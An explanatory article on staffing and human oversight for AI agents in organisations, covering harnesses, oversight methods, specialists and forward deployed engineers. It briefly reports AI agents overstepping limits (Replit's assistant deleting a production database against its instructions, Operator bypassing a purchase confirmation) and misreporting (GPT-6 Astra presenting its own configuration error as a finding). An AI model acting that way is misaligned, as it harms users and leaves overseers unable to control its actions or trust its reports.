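# Domain specialists and human oversight in deploying AI agents in organisations

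## What an AI agent does in an organisation and who is involved

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using software tools. A language model is a program that takes in and produces text, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies, hospitals and public bodies now use agents for work that employees used to do, such as writing and testing software, answering customers, and preparing decisions on claims and applications. They still need people who know the task well enough to tell a right result from a wrong one, people who can build the system and connect it to the organisation's records, and someone with the authority to check the agent and stop it.

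### One request, from goal to result

Suppose a customer writes to a household insurer to ask whether it will pay the £2,400 a plumber wants for repairing a burst pipe. A chatbot can explain what household policies usually cover and, if an employee pastes in the policy, draft a reply. The employee still has to find the policy, check that it was in force, compare the plumber's price with others, record the decision and release the money.

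An agent receives a goal rather than a question, such as to settle an insurance claim or pass it to a person with reasons. The model first writes a plan, which might be to fetch the claim and the policy, check the dates, look for exclusions, compare the price and write up a decision. It then produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the software to use and the information to send it, here the policy database and the customer's number. Ordinary software, not the model, reads the call, searches the database and adds the result to the model's input. The model then chooses its next step based on that result. If the policy excludes slow leaks, the plan changes, and the agent may request the plumber's report before it checks the price. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final result or the software reaches a limit on time or steps. The outputs are a decision in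 the claims system, a letter to the customer, perhaps a payment order, and a log of the agent's steps.

Not every task calls for this much freedom. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, summarises advice that the AI company Anthropic gave developers in 2024. Anthropic recommended trying a single call to the model first, using a fixed sequence of steps where the steps are known in advance, and letting the model choose its next action only where the steps depend on what it finds along the way. Many burst-pipe claims would fit a fixed sequence, but those with a missing report or an ambiguous clause would not.

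### Model, harness, tools and permissions

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It gives the model its tools, files and instructions, and sets its limits. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula agent = model + harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) uses an example from Anthropic's documentation, in which Claude Code, a programming agent, is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. The distinction matters to buyers because two insurers can rent the same model and end up with agents of very different quality if one harness fetches the right policy documents and the other does not.

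*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) divides the harness into four parts. A loop feeds the model the current state of the task, runs the tools the model calls and returns the results. The tools are the actions the agent can take, which in the claims office might include searching the policy database, sending a letter and ordering a payment. Context management selects what goes into the limited text a model can process at once. Permissions determine what the agent may do without a person's confirmation. The paper adds that harnesses tend to become simpler as models improve, and that developers now train models inside particular harnesses. An organisation that replaces its model may therefore find that the old harness doesn't suit the new model.

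*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) treats an agent's facts and its procedure as separate components because they fail separately. An agent may have every document it needs but stall because it lacks guidance, or it may have a sound procedure but be misled by an outdated document. In the claims office, an agent might have the full policy but no rule for a leak that began before the cover did, or it might follow its procedure correctly but apply last year's wording. A claims handler would spot either fault far sooner than the engineer who built the system.

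The same paper also distinguishes permissions from sandboxing, which confines the agent to an isolated computing environment. The sandbox limits what the agent can do at all, and permissions determine which of those actions it may take without asking. A plain-language instruction is a weaker safeguard than either. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recall in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the software company Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database, the live one a service runs on, although its instructions forbade it.

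### The organisations and the people

Deploying an agent usually involves two organisations. The provider supplies the AI system, and the deployer uses it in its own work. The insurer is a deployer. Its provider is the software company that sold it the claims agent, and that company may itself rent the model from a third firm. Laws on AI give providers and deployers different duties. The provider's staff know how the system works, while the deployer's staff know what a correct claims decision looks like.

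A firm that builds its own claims agent takes on the provider's work as well as the deployer's. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. Of the respondents whose organisations use AI, 32 per cent said their employer had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with coding agents.

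Five roles recur inside the deployer, though in a small firm one person may fill several. The process owner is the manager who answers for the work as a whole, here the head of claims, and who can change how the work runs. That authority matters because deploying agents well can mean redesigning a department's workflows, which an engineer cannot order. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that, in the experience of Adobe, Salesforce, the IT services company Kyndryl and the mining company Freeport-McMoRan, agents deliver value when companies make fewer and better-aimed deployments, measure outcomes strictly, and have business teams willing to redesign their workflows from scratch.

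A domain specialist has working expertise in the task the agent performs. In the example, this is an experienced claims handler; elsewhere it may be a nurse, an underwriter or a process engineer. The specialist can say what a good result looks like and knows the cases the manual doesn't cover.

A software engineer builds the harness, connects it to the organisation's systems and finds out why it fails. A forward deployed engineer does this work inside the organisation that uses the system, often while employed by the provider, to learn what the organisation needs and build it. Finding the cause of a failure can be hard even for the people who made the agent. When users of Anthropic's research agent complained that it missed readily available information, the developers could not tell whether the problem lay in its search queries, its choice of sources or a broken tool. They found the causes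 only after adding a trace of each run, as Ge and colleagues recount.

The overseer is the person the organisation assigns to watch, check, correct or stop the agent. A claims handler may well take this role, but a specialist who sees an error may lack the authority to stop it, and an overseer who has that authority but no expertise may not recognise when to use it. Finally, the risk or compliance officer, usually from outside the team that builds the agent, makes sure the whole arrangement complies with the law, the regulator's requirements and the firm's own rules.

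### Capability and reliability

Reliability is how consistently a system works correctly over time under stated conditions. Capability is how hard a task the system can do, and a system can have one without much of the other. In the autumn of 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave several models tasks from its employees' work. One of the two best performers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other models, which takes real skill, but it set their token budget (the amount of text they could process or produce) so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A reader who saw only the write-up would have had little reason to suspect that the settings were the cause.

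Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two standard sets of tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which they break down into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their paper dates from early 2026, before the current models came out, so its scores are old, but its reasoning about averages still applies. Two claims agents could each decide 95 claims in 100 correctly and still need different amounts of staff to check their work. If one goes wrong only on flats with shared pipes, the insurer can send those claims to a person and leave the rest unchecked. If the other goes wrong at random, the insurer has to check all hundred claims to find the five errors. Errors also differ in severity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most failures of agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so an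 error count that treats a clumsy letter and a payment to the wrong account as equal will mislead.

### Three ways to oversee an agent

A person can oversee an agent before, during or after its actions. In prior approval, a person must agree before the agent takes a given action. For example, the claims agent prepares a payment and a handler releases it. In live monitoring, a person watches the agent work and can step in. A supervisor might follow its customer conversations on a screen and take one over. In later review, a person checks the agent's results and records after it has acted, such as by reopening a sample of last week's settled claims.

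Prior approval can stop a mistake before it does any harm, but it makes the agent wait, takes up a person's time at every gate, and works only if the software actually stops for approval. Rabanser and colleagues mention a case in which Operator, an OpenAI agent, made a purchase that bypassed the user's confirmation. Live monitoring suits work that moves at a person's pace, but is poorly suited to an agent that takes dozens of steps a minute. Later review takes the least effort for large volumes, but it cannot undo a payment, and its value depends on what the reviewer looks at. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends measuring the whole course of a task and not only its result. In the Epoch case, the empty answers were visible in the runs but not in the conclusion.

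An insurer can match oversight to risk by requiring approval for large payments and checking a sample of small ones. Many firms are willing to drop human approval for some actions. In an August 2026 survey of organisations that deploy agents, run by the news site VentureBeat, 56 per cent of respondents already let certain changes to live systems go through on automated checks alone or were building towards that within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the July figure was 75 per cent. Both surveys found a majority, but the 19-point fall in one month may owe as much to who answered as to any change of mind, so the trend is doubtful.

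### Agents in late 2026

Agents are now very capable, especially on tasks where a machine can check the answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original results. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are still improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure. Task length measures capability, but a 50 per cent success rate would be too low for an insurer's claims desk. Agents are weaker at work that depends on judgement. Newsroom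 America also reports that METR's staff had models design new evaluations and found none of the evaluations useful. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a test at Epoch in which six models attempted 11 tasks. The best two met 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees, and every piece of work would have needed revision or been sent back. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models, and again none met the standard.

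Most adoption statistics count AI of any kind. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of American businesses using AI at 17 to 20 per cent between December 2025 and May 2026. By early October it had reached 24.6 per cent, according to the Census data charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. For firms with 250 or more employees, Willison (2026) calculates a recent average of 40.7 per cent in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports a higher figure from an index by the payments company Ramp, with more than half of businesses paying for AI in September, but the index is based on the corporate spending Ramp can see, not a national sample. The best recent source on agents in particular is the McKinsey survey. Among respondents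 at organisations with revenues of $1 billion or more, 40 per cent said that their employer had taken agents beyond the pilot stage in at least one part of the business, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent.

The need for people shifts as the models change. Epoch removed the task of making basic charts from its test because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step, but they still do the rest of the work themselves or correct what the models produce. Any organisation with an agent has to decide which people it needs, at which step and for how long, and revisit that decision with each new model.

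## Deciding which people a deployment needs

Organisations that run agents have mostly kept people closely involved in the agents' work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main survey results come from the 86 responses that described an agent in production or in a pilot. Of those agents, 68 per cent ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent ran fewer than five. For 74 per cent, people checked outputs as part of evaluation. The organisation's own employees were the main users of 52 per cent of the agents, while 40 per cent served customers. Interviewed teams said they started with employees because errors do less harm inside the firm and someone is at hand to correct them.

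One of the 20 cases is an agent that prepares requests for a health insurer to approve a treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks. The team fixed this sequence in advance, but the agent decides how to carry out each step. Sixteen of the 20 cases followed a structured workflow like this. Fifteen of the 20 had no set of test cases with known answers and relied on monitoring, users' feedback and comparisons between versions. Where teams used a second language model to grade the agent's work, experts still read the low-confidence outputs and a random sample of the rest.

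These figures are less certain than they look. Respondents could skip any question, so the result on steps rests on 60 answers and the one on evaluation on 31, which means the 74 per cent is 23 agents. Respondents could also tick several evaluation methods, so the figure doesn't show that people did most of the checking, although the paper's abstract says they did. Most respondents were engineers or other technical staff, so the study largely reports engineers' views of specialists. The researchers reached many respondents through events at Berkeley and their own networks, and the interviewed teams were concentrated in the Americas. Because the main results leave out agents that never reached a pilot, they can't show whether deployments with fewer people failed more often. Pan and colleagues offer the results as evidence of how teams approach deployment, rather than as fixed estimates of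 how common each practice is.

Later surveys suggest somewhat looser supervision, though they asked different people different questions. LangChain, which sells software for building agents, received 1,340 responses to its *State of Agent Engineering* survey in late 2025. It put the use of human review at 59.8 per cent and of model graders at 53.3 per cent. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of software practitioners published in October 2026, 52.3 per cent said they check the result once the agent has finished, 40.2 per cent let it run with little monitoring, and 30.8 per cent review changes step by step. The shares overlap because people supervise different tasks differently. Programmers also have compilers and automated tests to catch many mistakes. As Pan and colleagues point out, most agents work without any such quick signal, so programmers' habits are a poor guide to supervising agents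 in other work, such as handling refunds.

### What each person knows or may decide

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) updated its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 20 May 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework includes an example from the professional services firm PwC Singapore, which uses an agent to draft sections of internal reports. The owner of the use case confirms that it meets a business need and is accountable for human oversight. A technology risk team advises on access rights and data sources. An in-house engineering group builds and monitors the agent, and subject specialists correct and approve each draft before anyone relies on it.

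Of these people, only the process owner can decide what the agent is for and what the organisation will accept from it. For example, an engineer building a refund agent might need to know whether it may repay a customer who has lost the receipt. If no one owns the process, the engineer has to guess, and the guess becomes company policy without any manager agreeing to it.

A domain specialist can recognise results that look right but are wrong. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that had too few such specialists. One of the researchers spent 12 weeks with three developers at a university who were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. A chatbot is not an agent, but the staffing problem is the same. The developers first drew up criteria for a good answer from advice they found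 online, and judged them too generic. Their project manager, who had tried to work without experts, rated the criteria six out of ten and guessed that experts could raise them to nine.

The team then brought in experts to revise the criteria. When the experts found it tedious to rate whole conversations, the developers took over the rating because they believed the workshops had taught them how an expert would judge. The developers had also expanded about 130 dialogues, written with 18 experts, into 1,000 synthetic ones for training, which they did not evaluate directly. The specialists gradually lost their role because they were tired and the developers were available, though nobody had decided to drop them. The study ended before the chatbot went into long-term use, so the consequences are unknown.

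Specialists without an engineer can see problems but struggle to fix them. In the same project, experts noticed that the automated grader disagreed with them, but they had no way to see immediately how changing a criterion affected the scores, so they made only small edits. An engineer also knows how the organisation's systems fit together, which is often the harder part of the job. In Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026*, 46 per cent of respondents named integration with existing systems as a challenge, and 42 per cent named data access and quality.

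An overseer needs the authority to refuse the agent's work and enough time to read it. In some cases the law requires the deployer to appoint an overseer. IMDA advises that overseers should have expertise in the work they check and training in how agents typically fail. It gives the example of a person who has an agent write software but lacks the engineering knowledge to review the code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of 17 developers experienced in supervising agents, predicts that people with a less accurate understanding of agents will struggle more than these developers did.

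The risk or compliance officer is the easiest person to leave out, because the people building the agent rarely notice the absence. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69 per cent of deployed agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data, among those for which respondents described data handling. Yet only 3 per cent of respondents ranked governance as their greatest challenge and 17 per cent ranked compliance, compared with 38 per cent for technical performance. Engineers who set their own priorities will probably work on performance first, and the team may not consider who is allowed to see the data until a customer asks.

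One person can safely combine some of these roles. A head of customer service who has recently handled refunds can be both process owner and specialist. It is riskier for the engineer to stand in for the specialist, as the university developers did, because the same misunderstanding can then affect both the system and its tests. A manager with a target for speed should not be the only person who decides how much checking the agent needs.

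### Three deployments compared

The table lists who must be present for three agents in a mid-sized organisation. The research assistant searches internal documents and drafts summaries for 50 employees. The refund agent handles 500 requests a week, and the clinical agent prepares 200 requests a week for health insurers to approve. All the hours are assumptions chosen to show proportions.

| Agent | Design (illustrative hours in total) | Release (illustrative hours in total) | Daily running (illustrative hours a week) |
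|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research assistant | Process owner 4; employee who knows the documents 8; engineer 60; risk officer 2 | Same employee marks 30 answers, 5; process owner approves release, 1 | Users check their own summaries; same employee follows up reported errors, 1; engineer 2 |
| Customer refund agent | Head of customer service 10; two experienced support workers 30; engineer 150; risk officer 10 | Support workers mark 200 past cases, 17; head sets the payment limit, 2; risk officer 5 | Support worker with power to refuse payments 7; engineer 4; head 1 |
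| Clinical insurance approvals | Head of department 20; nurses who prepare requests now 80; doctor 15; engineer 300; privacy and compliance officer 30 | Two nurses separately mark 200 past requests, 67; doctor settles disagreements, 8; compliance officer 10; head approves release, 2 | Nurse checks every request, 20; doctor advises on doubtful ones, 2; engineer 6; compliance officer 1 |

The university team held three 90-minute workshops with two paid experts, or about nine hours of expert time if both attended each one. One expert managed two or three simulated conversations in 15 to 20 minutes before they became repetitive. At that pace, 130 dialogues would take between 11 and 22 hours. Regulated work takes far longer. In the insurance approvals case that Pan and colleagues describe, the team had no public data to test against and spent months collecting and labelling its own.

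The research assistant needs the fewest people because its users can check its summaries against the source documents. Employees can't do this when the subject is unfamiliar to them, so someone who knows the documents should still follow up on errors.

A refund agent pays out money, and its hard cases depend on small details. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online retailer. In December 2025 the best model failed about 40 per cent of them. Newer models have replaced those, so the score is out of date, but one of the mistakes shows what a support worker contributes. Asked to find messages that belonged under "returns", GPT-5 missed one from a parent who wanted a refund for something a child had bought without permission. The parent mentioned that the parcel had arrived, which made it a return.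 Experienced support workers had designed the tasks, so the test also depended on them. The seven hours a week in the table allow a support worker four minutes each for 50 large refunds and a sample of 50 small ones.

Errors in clinical requests come to light late. The team in the insurance case learned of them through the financial losses or delays in patients' approvals that the errors caused. In the table, a nurse therefore spends six minutes checking every request before it is sent. If a nurse needs half an hour to prepare a request by hand, 200 requests a week take 100 hours. Checking them takes 20 hours, so the agent still frees most of those 100 hours.

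### Whether better models make specialists unnecessary

Many managers hope to skip most of this staffing, and the case for doing so has become stronger. Current models can supply much of the knowledge in a profession's textbooks. A provider can build an industry's common rules into a ready-made agent and spread the cost of its own specialists over hundreds of customers. Already in 2025, 18 per cent of respondents with deployed agents in a survey by Pan and colleagues gave a reduced need for expertise from several disciplines as a reason to use them. An agent can also interview the customer, which has been the forward deployed engineer's job.

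Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), at the software company Oracle, tested that last possibility in *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* They started from a real project in which one engineer had spent four months building a system that turns questions in ordinary language into database queries. From the project's records they listed 17 requirements, along with six decisions that the customer had left open. A language model played the customer, beginning with a vague request and then using the list to answer questions. Fifteen models played the engineer. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, recovered 81.7 per cent of the requirements missing from the opening request, while models with downloadable weights recovered between 42 and 49 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol found more requirements than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, in fewer rounds of questions.

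The agents were weaker at using what the customer told them. Across all the models, the final lists of requirements left out 21 per cent of the facts the customer disclosed. One run captured 82 per cent of the requirements but omitted the limit on response time, which the system had to meet to pass. Liu and colleagues then had four models build the system, each in two ways. Only two of the eight attempts met all three acceptance criteria, and both were less accurate than the human engineer's system. One of the failed attempts scored 76 per cent on a standard test with a pass mark of 60, but 13 of 100 real queries failed to compile, and the limit was 10.

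The comparison isn't entirely fair to the agents. The engineer had four months and ran about 200 evaluations, whereas the agents had 12 hours of computing time for training and often left much of it unused. Training a model is also harder than what most deployments require, since 14 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used models without further training. GPT-5.6 Sol also passed a test that it had narrowly failed when it ran in a different harness. Later agents may well match the engineer.

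They would still need someone to interview. The simulated customer had every known answer ready because a person had already spent several months working out the requirements with a real customer. In a real insurer or hospital, much of that knowledge is unwritten, and the staff who have it may not think to mention it. No model, however good, could have settled the six open decisions. An agent could at best record them and pass them to someone with the authority to choose. The experiment therefore supports cutting the engineer's hours, but provides little evidence for removing the specialist or the process owner.

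Evidence from NASA supports the same conclusion. In *Collaborative Agent Reasoning Engineering (CARE)* (2026), an agent for finding Earth science data, designed jointly by specialists and developers, outperformed a baseline with the same model and tools. This suggests that a good model with the right tools is not enough, although the result does not isolate what the specialists added because the whole design method differed.

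Ready-made agents save work where firms follow the same rules, as with a standard tax form, but save less where each firm has its own exceptions. One provider that Pan and colleagues interviewed adjusts its agent by hand for each client based on feedback, so a specialist at the client still has to supply that feedback. A firm can reasonably do without a dedicated specialist when mistakes are easy to undo and either the user or software can check the result. Refunds only partly meet these conditions, and clinical requests barely meet them.

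### What small firms can do

Small firms already run agents without a full team. In LangChain's survey, 50 per cent of respondents at organisations with fewer than 100 people had agents in production, compared with 67 per cent at organisations of 10,000 or more. But 63 per cent of all respondents worked in technology, where the founder may well be an engineer, so the figure for small organisations is weak evidence about a small law office or a dental practice.

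Such a firm should begin with a task that someone there already does well. A receptionist who has rearranged dental appointments for ten years is a domain specialist, whatever the job title. The receptionist can write down the rules, then use a model to generate questions about them and draft the instructions. The receptionist should compare the draft with the original notes line by line, because the agents in the Oracle study lost about a fifth of what the customer told them. Liu and colleagues also recommend that a person review the requirements before building starts.

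A firm that lacks expertise can hire a specialist for a few hours at the points where it matters most. An outside accountant could spend a day marking past cases before a bookkeeping agent goes live, then an hour a month reading a sample of its work. The firm can also hire embedded engineers, though a ready-made agent may need none. Before buying a ready-made agent, the firm should ask the provider what it can do, how it handles data, whether it logs its tool calls and whether the customer can restrict its access. If the security and control features are missing, IMDA suggests looking for another product or limiting how the agent is used, for example by keeping sensitive data away from it.

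It also helps to have the agent draft work for staff at first, while a person sends each letter or releases each payment. In a two-person firm, the partner who did not set up the agent should check its work. If neither partner can tell whether the agent has done a task correctly, and an outside specialist costs too much, the firm should not use the agent for that task.

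## Hiring, renting or training embedded engineers

A deployer that has found its process owner and domain specialist still needs someone to build the agent. It can bring in a forward deployed engineer (FDE) from the provider or a consultancy, or use one of its own. Embedded engineers often spend only part of the week with the customer. *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) collects job adverts in which the software company Palantir expected its engineers to spend about a quarter of their time with customers, and the healthcare company Commure up to half. Many FDEs spend much of their remaining time with the provider's product team.

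### What the engineer does week by week

Engagements vary widely in length. Uber's internal teams finish in ten working days, while the engineer in Oracle's text-to-database project took four months. Suppose the household insurer with the burst-pipe claims brings in an engineer for 12 weeks.

The engineer spends the first week finding out which kinds of claim take up most of the handlers' hours, what an error costs and which records the software can reach. In the second week, the head of claims chooses a workflow. OpenAI (2026) describes starting its own engagements in the same way, with the customer's managers and operating teams helping to select a small number of workflows after a diagnosis. Uber weighs scale, repetition, business impact and the availability of data. On those criteria, burst pipes would probably be a better choice than subsidence, because the claims are more numerous and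 more alike.

In weeks three and four, the engineer sits beside an experienced handler and notes each step, including those missing from the manual. For example, the handler may phone the plumber whenever an invoice doesn't say which room flooded. Uber's engineers watch the work before anyone chooses what to automate. This order is safer if there is time, since a diagram can make a workflow look simple by leaving out the awkward parts.

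In weeks five to eight, the engineer connects the model to the claims and policy systems, writes the harness and shows the handler a working version every few days. Unsettled questions come up at this stage. In the Oracle project, the customer had not decided whether the system's database commands could change records or only read them. The insurer might find that it has never decided whether software may reject a claim, which is a decision for the head of claims rather than the engineer.

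In weeks nine and ten, handlers who did not help build the agent try it on their own claims. Uber spends four of its ten days on this step, twice as long as on building, to find out whether an agent made with one employee also works for others. In the last two weeks, the insurer's staff take over running, changing and repairing the agent while the engineer is still there to help.

### From Palantir to the expansion of 2026

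According to Salesforce, a software company that now hires such engineers itself, Palantir created the role in the early 2010s, when it placed engineers with customers, mostly government agencies. Palantir called them Deltas and, as Orosz recounts, employed more of them than ordinary software engineers until 2016. One worked on the final assembly line at the aircraft maker Airbus. OpenAI set up its own team in 2025.

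The large sums came in 2026, when four technology providers committed roughly $9 billion between 4 May and 15 July, according to *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* by the research and advisory firm Forrester. The first four rows of the table show these commitments.

| Company | Announcement in 2026 | Money | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deployment Company, 11 May | More than $4 billion | About 150 from Tomoro, a firm that OpenAI agreed to buy |
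| Microsoft | Frontier Company, 2 July | $2.5 billion | 6,000 |
| Anthropic and investors | Services firm, 4 May; launched as Ode with Anthropic, 15 July | $1.5 billion | Team of the services firm Fractional AI, with Anthropic engineers |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | FDE organisation, 30 June | $1 billion | – |
| Google Cloud | Support for partner firms | $750 million | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Frontier Academy, 2 October | $100 million | 10,000 to train by the end of 2027 |

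These sums show what sellers and their investors expect to earn from the work, but they are little evidence of what customers gain. They also cover different kinds of spending. OpenAI will use part of its $4 billion to buy other firms, while Google's money goes to partners.

Two of the new companies aim at different customers. The Deployment Company, which is majority-owned by OpenAI, says it works on complex problems in demanding environments. Ode is a standalone company for mid-sized businesses, run by the founders of Fractional AI, according to Hellman & Friedman (2026), one of its investors. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) lists community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems as organisations that lack the staff to deploy AI alone. Its example is a network of medical practices, where engineers would work with clinicians and IT staff to build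 tools for documentation, medical coding and insurers' approvals.

The academy trains people who stay with their present employers. Anthropic's *Claude Frontier Academy* (2026) lists engineers in the first cohorts from consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte, and from the bank Morgan Stanley and the drug company Novo Nordisk. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic拟斥资1亿美元培训万名工程师* (2026) that they begin with several days of classes and a simulated project, which runs from choosing a use case to a security review and a handover. Those who pass an assessment spend 12 weeks on a real project at their own organisation, using Anthropic's model Claude. The first certificates are due in early 2027, so the course has no graduates to judge it by yet. The budget works out at $10,000 per engineer.

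### Provider, consultancy or own staff

A provider's engineer knows the model well and can reach the people who develop it. OpenAI presents this as the main advantage of its Deployment Company, whose engineers can build for abilities that its models don't have yet. Using a provider's engineer may also be the fastest way to start for a firm without software engineers. But an engineer from OpenAI, whose job is to connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data, has little reason to tell the customer if a rival's cheaper model, or a fixed sequence of steps with no agent, would settle the burst-pipe claims just as well.

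Consultancies can supply more people. Forrester expects platform companies to manage hundreds of embedded engineers and only the largest consultancies to manage thousands, but doubts they can do so without slipping back into projects that end at launch. A consultancy may also know the customer's industry and work with several providers. Accenture, for example, opened an FDE practice for Microsoft's products in March 2026, and in September agreed with Google Cloud to send 1,000 engineers to large customers. Working with several providers should make a consultancy's advice on which model to use more neutral, but the customer ought to ask about its other interests. Bain, Capgemini and McKinsey have all invested in OpenAI's Deployment Company and have engineers in Anthropic's academy.

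The customer's owners may have an interest too. OpenAI says the investment firms and consultancies behind the Deployment Company back more than 2,000 businesses. If a company's owner holds a stake in the Deployment Company, the company should have someone without a stake compare the offers.

A firm's own engineers already know its systems and will still be there when the agent fails a year later. Whether the firm can assign them to this work depends mostly on whether it has engineers to spare, as Uber did.

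### Uber's internal teams

Uber picked about 30 engineers who were skilled with AI and knew its internal systems, and put them to work with specialists in departments such as finance, law and human resources. In two months it ran 16 of these "agentic pods". State of AI's *Uber's "Agentic Pods" Show What Happens When AI Moves Beyond Engineering* (2026) reports that an analysis of how to allocate capital across 150 cities went from 15 hours to 30 minutes, a financial report from two days to ten minutes, and quality checks on marketing web pages from two weeks to under an hour.

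The figures come from a LinkedIn post by Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppali Naga. Forrester gives two of the same numbers and also relies on Naga's account of the pods, so it is unlikely to be an independent check. The figures don't cover how often each task comes up, how long people spend checking the result or how many errors get through. A saving of 14.5 hours matters far more if the analysis runs every week than if it runs once a year. The experiment also took about 320 days of engineers' time, plus the specialists' time, assuming two engineers per pod. That assumption comes from dividing 30 engineers among 16 pods, although State of AI describes one engineer paired with one specialist.

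Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) to investors attribute slower hiring partly to productivity gains from AI, but they cover every use of AI in the company and so don't isolate the effect of this method. Uber has at least continued the method beyond the experiment and is forming a permanent team for it. Uber's *Scaling AI in Legal*, published in October, describes an agent that reviews contracts for the company's lawyers. A software engineer, a product manager and a senior legal director helped write the paper.

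The largest gains came from redesigning whole workflows, which included removing approval steps that seemed to have lost their purpose and handovers between staff. Newcomers can be good at this, and Naga was surprised by how quickly the engineers noticed problems that the departments had stopped seeing. But an engineer who has spent two days watching claims handlers can't know whether a second signature is a leftover habit or a regulator's requirement, so someone from risk or compliance should look at each approval before the team removes it.

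State of AI argues that other companies can copy the method without Uber's size. The two days of watching and the fixed deadline look easy to copy, but engineers like Uber's are harder to find. By Naga's count, 99 per cent of them already used AI tools, and they had written more than 2,500 skill files, which are instructions for an agent on how to do a class of tasks. Uber's rival Lyft needs fewer engineers per agent. In *Let Domain Experts Build the Agents*, Lorica (2026) interviews two Lyft employees whose team is building a platform on which specialists make customer-facing agents themselves, with tools that the engineers supply. This suits a firm with many specialists and few engineers, as long as someone other than the specialist who made an agent also tests it.

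### Criticisms of the role

Some of this work is consulting under a new name. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, writes that the person who sets up a customer's agent is often a professional services employee, "sometimes rebranded" as a forward-deployed engineer (FDE). Forrester thought the same of Deloitte's new practice in December 2025. Orosz found that many startups also use FDEs to win over undecided customers, which is closer to sales.

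IBM replies that customers judge embedded teams by measurable business results rather than by hours billed, as they used to judge consultants. IBM sells such teams, so this is also a sales argument. Orosz, who has less at stake, distinguishes them differently, noting that many forward-deployed engineers write code for the provider's core product as well as for the customer. A buyer can check the contract for both measurable results and work on the core product. If the engineer writes no production code, can't get the product changed and is paid the same regardless of results, the service is ordinary consulting, though it may still be worth paying for.

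Organisations should be careful about paying engineers by results for building agents. If an insurer pays an engineer for each claim that an agent settles without human involvement, the engineer has a reason to build an agent that refers too few claims to handlers. The insurer should also count incorrect claim payments and complaints when it measures results.

A harsher criticism is that embedded engineers compensate for unfinished products. If every insurer needs someone on site for three months to make a claims agent work, the provider might do better to fix the agent. Sellers answer that the gap is in the customer's organisation, and a16z compares an agent to a new employee who needs training and access to internal systems. The Oracle project partly supports them, because the customer's real questions and its database's dialect differed from those in the standard tests, and even a polished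 product would have needed that local work. This argument doesn't cover setting up the same connection to the same claims software for a tenth insurer, so a buyer can reasonably ask what the provider's engineers did for its last few customers and how much of that work is now standard.

Dependence on the provider is the most serious criticism, because it grows as the deployment succeeds. Forrester notes that leaving a platform becomes more expensive as a customer's data, workflows and knowledge build up around it. The academy doesn't remove the problem, since it trains a customer's engineers on Claude. Providers can fairly reply that close integration makes the agent useful, and that systems built with their help will improve as new models arrive.

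Uber shows one way to limit the dependence. For programming, it chooses models by their benchmark results instead of keeping a single default, and it has moved some tasks to cheaper models or to open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Constantin (2026) reports in *Uber gives more than 30,000 staff OpenAI's ChatGPT Work agent* that Uber still relies on outside models and in October gave the agent to more than 30,000 employees. A smaller firm could rerun its test cases on a second provider's model once or twice a year. It would then know how switching would affect accuracy, and could use the results to bargain when the contract comes up for renewal. It should test the harness along with the model, since either can change the result.

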